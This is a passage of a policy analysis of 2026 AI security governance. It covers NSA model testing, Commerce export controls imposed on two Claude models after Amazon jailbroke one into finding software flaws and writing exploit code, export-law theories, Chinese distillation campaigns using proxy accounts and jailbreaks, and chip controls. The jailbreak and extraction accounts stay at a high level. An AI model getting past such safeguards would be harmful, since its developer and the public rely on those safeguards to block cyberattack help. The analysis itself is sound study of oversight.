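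The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A lab that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape designation, and a foreign service could learn which attacks the NSA fears most. Neither reason applies to the rules on confidentiality or the criteria for choosing partners. Publishing these would still leave the administration the flexibility its defenders say it needs to keep up with the technology, because an agency can revise a published document as often as a secret one. Secrecy has not prevented confusion at the companies either. KQ2 reported that in late August, people at the labs were still unsure which types of model the government would review.

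### The Super Intelligence Force

In the last days of September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said that they had signed a voluntary accord, under which the industry would in effect police itself. On October 4 he announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads this "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent. The force reports to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to produce a report.

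The arrangement gives mixed evidence on whether the administration sees AI as a security matter first. The administration chose an intelligence chief to run AI policy, but the force is also supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, and Ferguson's agency protects consumers and competition. Clayton became known as a financial regulator when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Two weeks after the announcement, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the force was focusing on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Using current law would let the administration put pressure on the labs without asking Congress for new powers or formally abandoning the disclaimer in the June order.

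### Should an intelligence agency test the models?

Under Biden's memorandum, a civilian office led the testing of frontier models and the NSA had a supporting role. The June order has the NSA decide which models count as dangerous in cybersecurity and gives NIST a consultative role. CAISI keeps its own testing agreements with the labs.

The NSA is clearly qualified to test the hacking abilities of AI models. Its staff break into well-defended foreign networks and defend classified American ones, so they can judge whether a model has found something new or repeated a technique that every intelligence service knows. They also have secret information about what Russian and Chinese hackers can already do. Without it, a tester can measure a model's skill but will find it harder to tell how much the model would add to an enemy's abilities. The agency also has secure buildings and vetted staff,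 which help protect the models it tests from foreign spies who would like to steal them.

The NSA's other job, gathering foreign intelligence, creates a conflict of interest. Before the order, a US official said that early access would partly serve to let the intelligence agencies "study and exploit" new models before Russia and China knew what they could do, according to *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a news report reposted by Simple News Channel. An agency with 30 days of early access to Kestrel could use it to find flaws in foreign networks without disclosing them, even though American companies use the same software. The order allows for "use" restrictions on the government's access, which may forbid this practice, but they are part of the unpublished framework.

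The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, also objects that no outside expert can catch the NSA's mistakes, because its director both sets the standard and decides who meets it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and do not take money from the labs they would assess. But they depend on the Pentagon and have worked for the agencies whose tests they would check, so they are better protected against pressure from the labs than from the NSA.

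The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes a broader argument for openness. When a model fails, outsiders need to know whether the developer made a mistake or could not have foreseen the fault, and a secret evaluation does not help them find out. The NSA's main business is intercepting communications, which gives civil liberties groups another reason for suspicion. The labs have many foreign customers, who might reasonably wonder what else the agency learned or asked for while it had access to a new American model.

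OpenAI had argued for a civilian body before any of this existed. Its March 2025 submission to the White House proposed a voluntary partnership under the Commerce Department, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Companies would have a single "front door" to the government, and the office behind it could call on experts from the security agencies. A practical advantage is that one office could look at cyber, biological and other risks together, while the NSA's benchmark covers only one of them. The proposal also appealed to OpenAI because the company wanted participating labs to get relief from state AI laws in return.

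A civilian office could publish its methods and most of its results, and leave the NSA to run the tests that depend on secrets. CAISI is the natural candidate, but it is small, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that it could review every model it might be sent. Officials also told it to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

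## Export controls on two Claude models

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest AI models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of new AI models. The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic shut the two models off for everyone, including Americans, and the controls lasted 18 days.

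### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block most cybersecurity requests. Anthropic set these classifiers to be very cautious, so they also blocked many requests that were probably harmless.

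A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anyone who jailbroke Fable 5 completely would have roughly what the Glasswing partners had. But most jailbreaks work for only one kind of request, while a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests. Much of the dispute was about how serious a jailbreak Amazon had found.

### The shutdown

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Bessent with his concerns, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials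 that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

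Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before it exported either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied "until further notice", and breaking it carried criminal and civil penalties. It made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own staff, so the company needed a licence to provide either model to a bank in London or to an Indian engineer at its San Francisco office.

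Under the export regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated abroad. Anthropic could not check this in real time, because an internet address shows only roughly where a user is, and a US company may employ foreign persons. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic could comply only by cutting everyone off. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, Anthropic might be able to keep Americans connected if Commerce issued a similar order.

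### Why the government acted

In the letter, Lutnick gave foreign espionage as the reason for the controls. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. Anthropic said he provided no specific details.

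Officials gave reporters other reasons. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this in their talks. These reasons could all be true, but they call for different remedies. A better classifier can stop a jailbreak but does not secure the government's own networks, and keeping a China-linked group from using Mythos would require vetting customers.

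David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly defended the controls. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but he had refused. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

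Anthropic's own statements support some of this case. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials learned on Thursday night that the public version's safeguards had a weakness, and they could not know by Friday how serious it was. Anthropic already blocked users in China, but the spies who used Claude in 2025 had got around this by lying about who they were.

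Even so, a ban based on nationality was a strange response to a jailbreak. It would have left Fable 5 available to American criminals and taken it away from British and Japanese security teams.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the night of the shutdown, described the reported jailbreak as narrow. It said that the software flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. After two more weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of the flaws. If these results are right,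 a Chinese spy agency could have got the same help from Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute about it. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, also objected to the government's response, which she said "seems way out of line". She had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, and she told Axios that the researchers had found the flaws by asking questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

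On this evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the jailbreak, but that doesn't mean it handled the Friday calls well. It could have switched Fable 5 off for the weekend while it made its case, which would have done far less damage than what followed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the letter would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

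The two sides also disagree about whether the government had cleared Fable 5 for release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval. A source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. No formal approval procedure existed, because the voluntary framework Trump had ordered on June 2 was not due until August 1.

Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth welcomed the controls as further proof that he had been right to expel the company. Sacks denied any connection, and an official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level. The warning had come from Amazon, an Anthropic investor with little reason to help the Pentagon retaliate. Still, the dispute may have made officials less willing to believe Amodei when he told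 them the jailbreak was minor.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, saying that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners". According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce had assessed the "diversion risks", the chance that a model would reach someone other than its approved user. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

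Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the requirements again. He left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could approve each of its users by name.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations while the company discussed wider access with the government.

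Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the technical case for the shutdown was weak.

The government gained a classifier, and Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work alongside government testers, provide a large amount of computing power, and share advance copies of its threat reports.

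### What the law counts as an export

The items covered by export law include physical objects, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. An engineer in Ohio who emails the blueprint of a controlled machine to a colleague in Toronto has exported technology.

If the colleague instead visited Ohio and studied the blueprint there, she could take the knowledge home without carrying a copy across the border. The regulations therefore count showing her the blueprint as an export to Canada, her home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the rule covers controlled technology and source code.

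Commerce normally controls an item by publishing a rule, but its Bureau of Industry and Security can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a stated export. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has often sent such letters about semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for particular buyers in China, and that public rules have often followed. The letter to Anthropic differed in covering every foreigner in the world.

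Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and neither fits the controls well. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817, is the part of the 2018 export law that covers "emerging and foundational" technologies. Under it, several departments identify technologies essential to national security, with a period for public comment, and Commerce then controls those technologies. Commerce can use temporary measures, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", according to the statute's text on GovInfo. The provision is broad enough for a worldwide control, but the interagency process comes first.

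The second, section 744.22 of the export regulations, allows Commerce to act faster but is narrower. It requires a licence for any item that an exporter knows is meant for military intelligence in China, Russia, Burma, Venezuela or a few other countries. Commerce can also tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to such a user. Applicants must include everything they know about the item's military-intelligence use, according to the regulation's text on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website. A company applying to let a Toronto hospital use Fable 5 would have had no such use to report.

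The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that what is publicly known about the models' hacking abilities provides a factual basis for Commerce's concern about foreign military intelligence. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that concern to control exports to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The best defence of the wider ban is that a Chinese spy can open an account in Paris. That risk is a good reason to check foreign customers more carefully, but a weak reason to cut them all off.

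### A prompt from Paris

Suppose someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, and a server in Virginia runs the model and sends back an answer. The model's weights stay in Virginia, so whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the law controls.

| If the law controls | The woman in Paris | A foreign engineer at Anthropic in the US | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No export | Deemed export if the engineer works with the weight files | Does not reach ordinary users |
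| Dangerous answers | Export only if the answer contains controlled technology | Deemed export under the same condition | The letter names no such answers |
| Any use of the model | Export, whatever she asks | Deemed export | Commerce has long treated remote use of software differently |

The weights are the easiest to fit into the law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the actual technology item. The Biden administration put them on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A control on weights would not affect the woman in Paris, because she never receives them. It would affect foreign researchers at Anthropic, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

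The answer does cross the Atlantic, but a recipe for onion soup contains nothing that Commerce controls. If she asked for working code to break into a bank and the safeguards failed, Rozenshtein thinks the answer could arguably count as technology, because the regulations also cover equipment and software for cyberattacks. This theory matches the danger best, but Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone make or use.

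Lutnick therefore needed the broadest theory, that using the model is itself an export. But Commerce had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown says that companies still rely on these opinions, which were on the bureau's website when the firm wrote. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote use, and many lawyers take this as a sign that Commerce lacked that power. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that is merely in doubt.

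Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal the model, because a rival can use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. With effort, an engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. So the possibility of extracting something valuable has not been enough to trigger the rule in the past. The distillation argument is also much stronger against a customer who sends ten million prompts than against one who sends a single prompt.

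Anthropic might also have been able to rely on an exemption, because the regulations do not cover software that its maker has already distributed widely. The essay describes this argument as plausible. However, Anthropic has distributed only access to Fable 5 and kept the weights private, so the argument is strongest if Commerce controls access.

Under the law as it stood in June, the woman who asked about soup probably received no export, while the one who got the attack code may have received one. That is awkward for a government worried about hackers, because a hacker who can use a model does not need to own it. Reddie (2026) makes a similar point in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noting that access to a capability crosses the border, while export law developed to control things.

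No court has had to decide whether the law allowed the order. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but Legion LegalTech, an American company that lost access to Fable 5 because it employs programmers in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 law and that no export classification covers models hosted in the cloud, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) and TechRadar's *Way out of line*. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, which ended the harm that Legion wanted a judge to stop.

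### Kessler's testimony

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 and, if not, on what basis it could skip that process.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the bureau does not necessarily consult them in the same way about is-informed letters.

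This may well be true of ordinary is-informed letters, but it does not settle the question about section 4817, under which other departments help decide which technologies Commerce may control. Commerce could avoid the problem by relying on section 744.22 alone, but it would then have to explain how a rule about military intelligence in a handful of countries covers a civilian in France.

Kessler also denied that the letter was "based on a phone call". He said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI was the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. Amazon had sent its report on a Thursday night, and the letter went out late on Friday afternoon. One working day is very little time to evaluate a jailbreak, but the government already knew a good deal about Fable 5 from testing it before its release.

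### The letter and the order of June 2

Lutnick did not legally contradict the president, because the order's disclaimer left export law unchanged. But companies reading the order would have concluded that they could release a model without permission, and by June 12 one of them needed permission to do so.

When Kessler was asked how the government could get the next lab to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the order's procedure. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, went further in October. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he considered export controls an appropriate way to deal with companies that do not cooperate. He cited Anthropic, which he said came under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back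 its model. His remarks suggest that the stated concern about foreign military intelligence was more the legal basis for the letter than its whole purpose.

OpenAI's next release suggests that the threat worked. On June 26 the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. It concludes that the process is voluntary "in name only", but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

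An ordinary licensing system would in some ways be easier on the labs. A company that applies for a licence can usually read the criteria beforehand, see the reasons for a refusal and appeal, whereas Anthropic had a phone call and 90 minutes. In an essay that same month, Amodei had asked for a government power to block dangerous models, so the company did not object to government power over releases as such. It wanted the power to come from a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) adds that officials lack proportionate remedies for the problems they find. With an intermediate power, Commerce might have ordered Anthropic to block Amazon's technique within a few days and left the rest of Fable 5 running.

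### No general rule by December

No other AI lab is publicly known to have received a similar letter from Commerce by early December 2026. Such letters are confidential, though, and the public learned of the one to Anthropic only because the company announced it and reporters obtained copies.

In November the bureau issued a general rule on remote access to what it calls "super intelligence technology", but BIS (2026) describes it as a rule about chips and servers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Commerce can regulate that hardware without deciding whether a model's answer is an export.

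Mayer Brown had suggested in June that Commerce publish a control in a temporary category of its list, with technical thresholds that every developer could read. Commerce had not done so by December. The voluntary framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it unclear which models the framework covered.

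## How China and Britain tie AI companies to their security agencies

The American government has had to bargain with AI companies, or threaten them, for most of what it wants from their models. The Chinese army can download some of China's best models without asking anyone. Britain's only frontier lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. The British government built its relationship with the labs mainly by offering to test their models.

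### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and defence sectors so that its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can use what private companies and universities develop. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy's origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. President Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence programme. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, but their goals seem unchanged. One goal is to make the inefficient state arms makers compete with newcomers.

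McFaul and his colleagues at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They then examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that report no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. But the old arms industry still leads, since eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

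The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The data exclude secret contracts, and the researchers counted virtual reality and logistics systems as AI. They also relied on companies' ownership disclosures, which may be incomplete in China. They do not claim that the fusion policy caused the pattern, since a modernising army might have turned to new suppliers anyway.

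### What the PLA asks for

The PLA was requesting language models by name by October 2024, when it sought the Beijing company Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. Interest grew in 2025 after DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, released a cheap and capable open-weight model. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in which the PLA requested tools built on DeepSeek. Private companies had won most of the contracts. These requests were a tiny share of the PLA's purchases, since its procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day.

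The PLA made more requests in 2026. In January it wanted servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it asked for four families of Chinese models that could work on a network with no internet connection. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, to help with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) takes these examples from a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, and notes that the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

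All of this is better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has, and so is the largest collection of requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 from 2023 and 2024, including ones for finding American ships and submarines, making deepfakes and controlling more than 80 aircraft at once. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests experiments. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Other researchers cannot easily check the examples because the documents are no longer online and the paper withholds references to them. Reuters similarly could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

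Some PLA specialists have doubts about DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau cite researchers at a Chinese artillery academy who found R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. The more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Chinese police were mostly using DeepSeek to draft documents.

In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and that PLA-related procurement records mentioned it more than 150 times. China's defence ministry called this a "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). The mentions alone do not show that the company helped, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a contractor can install the model on a military network without the company's help or knowledge. For the same reason, a Chinese lab that objected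 to autonomous weapons could do little to keep a published model out of them, whereas Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms.

### How far Beijing directs the labs

American officials and analysts tend to assume that the Chinese state can direct its AI companies as it likes. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China claims that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". It describes open-weight release as a strategy to make other countries dependent, and says the state supports it with investment funds and subsidised computing. An annex reports that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, but did not report what the visitors discussed.

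The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay written a few months before the House report, prefers the term "state steering". Beijing has little need to seize a lab because it can influence one through data rules, model registration, government purchases and access to computing. A lab run by bureaucrats could also lose its best engineers and fall behind. The essay finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. The Zhipu visits are the main public evidence against the essay's claim about Chinese labs, but a few meetings are a much weaker tie than the Pentagon's contracts with American labs.

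The clearest sign of tighter control is that, since early 2026, Chinese authorities have limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg's sources said in September that some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips (InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026)). China already had such limits for nuclear scientists and employees of state companies (정's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026)). Separate rules in force since September 15 allow exit bans on citizens who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Reports of the AI restrictions rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the restrictions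 cover.

Beijing's control over the models looks looser. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, lab leaders said that officials had not pressed them to stop publishing weights, although Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on advanced models (Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Beijing's position may change. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a cycle in which leaders tighten control or encourage growth depending on their confidence in the country's technology and economy. By 2025 they were confident about the technology but worried about the economy, which made their next move hard to predict.

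Judging by public evidence, the Chinese state has more power over its AI labs than the US government has over American ones, but it has used that power less for military purposes than the phrase "military-civil fusion" suggests. Evidence of secret contracts could change this judgement.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at finding software flaws. It can write 100,000 problems, send them to a stronger model, save the answers with their reasoning, and train its own model to produce similar text. The lab then benefits from some of the work that went into the stronger model. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American labs object when a competitor does it to their models without permission.

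According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. In April 2026, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" that used proxy accounts and jailbreaks (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

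In an advisory on September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The agencies also listed the models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. This level of detail is unusual in a public accusation and helps other labs recognise the same methods.

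It is less clear how much the companies gained. Labs train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a small share, although worked solutions to hard problems are far more useful for training than ordinary web pages. The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on extraction. Moonshot says it built its Kimi K3 model with its own innovations, and the Chinese government accuses American companies of similar practices. A claim of "awareness" is also much weaker than a claim that Beijing ordered the campaigns. China's internet regulator was reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot in September on suspicion of passing their users' requests to Claude, which would have sent Chinese data to an American company.

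Reuters found some evidence of military use in a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks. A university with ties to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to make training data for monitoring social media. Both American models were old or small. Some of the other examples, such as shrinking an image-recognition model to fit on a drone, involve distillation but not necessarily an American model.

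A lab can limit distillation by watching for suspicious accounts, but thousands of accounts that each ask ordinary questions look much like real customers. Toner (2026), who works at CSET, told the Senate that companies have to weigh stopping misuse against keeping their products easy to use. The NSA's offer to help labs protect their models is probably most useful against this kind of distillation.

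### Chips that never enter China

The US government applied the same security argument to hardware in its rule on remote computing, which took effect on November 19, 2026. Export controls had mainly covered shipments of advanced chips, so a Chinese lab could rent the chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, train a model there over the internet and download the weights. The new rule requires licences for chips used this way on a large scale.

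The rule covers companies with no military customers. The argument for this is that a civilian lab can train a model on American-designed chips and publish the weights, which the PLA can then download. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* makes this argument using procurement requests for models by DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. The argument is plausible, and open weights make the download easy. By the same reasoning, almost any large sale of computing power to a Chinese lab is a security question, whatever the lab intends.

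Some restricted chips still reach China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. That is far too few to train a frontier model, but enough to run one or adapt it for a particular task.

The rule can slow the training of future models but can't recall weights that are already public. According to the House committees, an American lab reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at about the level of Mythos Preview. That was five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and somewhat sooner than Rosen and Covino had expected. Chip controls also give the PLA a reason to prefer models that need less computing power. Cheung and Lau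 found that PLA researchers already praise DeepSeek for running on Huawei's less advanced processors.

### The feedback argument

The Cairo Review essay argues that Chinese and American suspicions reinforce each other. An official in Beijing who already assumes that American companies and agencies work together takes Amodei's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons as a sign of Washington's intentions. The official can point to a former NSA director on OpenAI's board, frontier models on classified networks and Biden's use of a defence law to demand test results. Beijing then has a reason to bring its own labs closer to the government. American analysts treat that as proof that the labs are arms of the state, and Washington adds controls that seem to confirm the official's assumption.

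Americans could see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a company defying its government and winning in a federal court. According to the essay, Chinese analysts saw it as proof that Washington would not let a company's values override national security once AI became strategically important. CNAS (2026) gives an American view of China, warning that the Chinese Communist Party could directly use Chinese companies' AI systems.

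Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the nuclear comparison because the company's chips are also used for video games and medical imaging. Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington agreed with him. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested an international body that might include China, modelled on the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The rivalry between China and the United States predates American AI labs' talk of national security. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion fifteen years before ChatGPT. Chinese leaders began to pay close attention to AI in 2017, and the following year Google gave up its Maven work and promised not to build weapons. The PLA's requests for ways to find American submarines and counter American satellites come from a military contest in the Pacific that does not depend on what a lab's chief executive writes. American security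 talk also does not explain all of Beijing's recent measures. Bloomberg linked Chinese officials' worries about losing talent to Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, which Beijing forced Meta to undo.

The reply explains convincingly how the rivalry began, and it gives little reason to think that milder speeches would end it. But the rivalry can still get worse, and actions probably matter more than language. When Lutnick cut off every foreigner from Fable 5, he gave a bank in Jakarta or São Paulo a practical reason to consider a Chinese open-weight model that Washington could not switch off. The essay predicts this effect, which would increase the dependence on Chinese AI that the House committees fear. Nobody has yet shown how many customers have switched for that reason, and the American companies that told the committees why they used Chinese models mostly cited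 cost and the freedom to customise them.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government built its ties with AI companies around testing. In 2023 it set up a taskforce with £100 million and appointed the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to its advisory board. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, part of the science and technology ministry.

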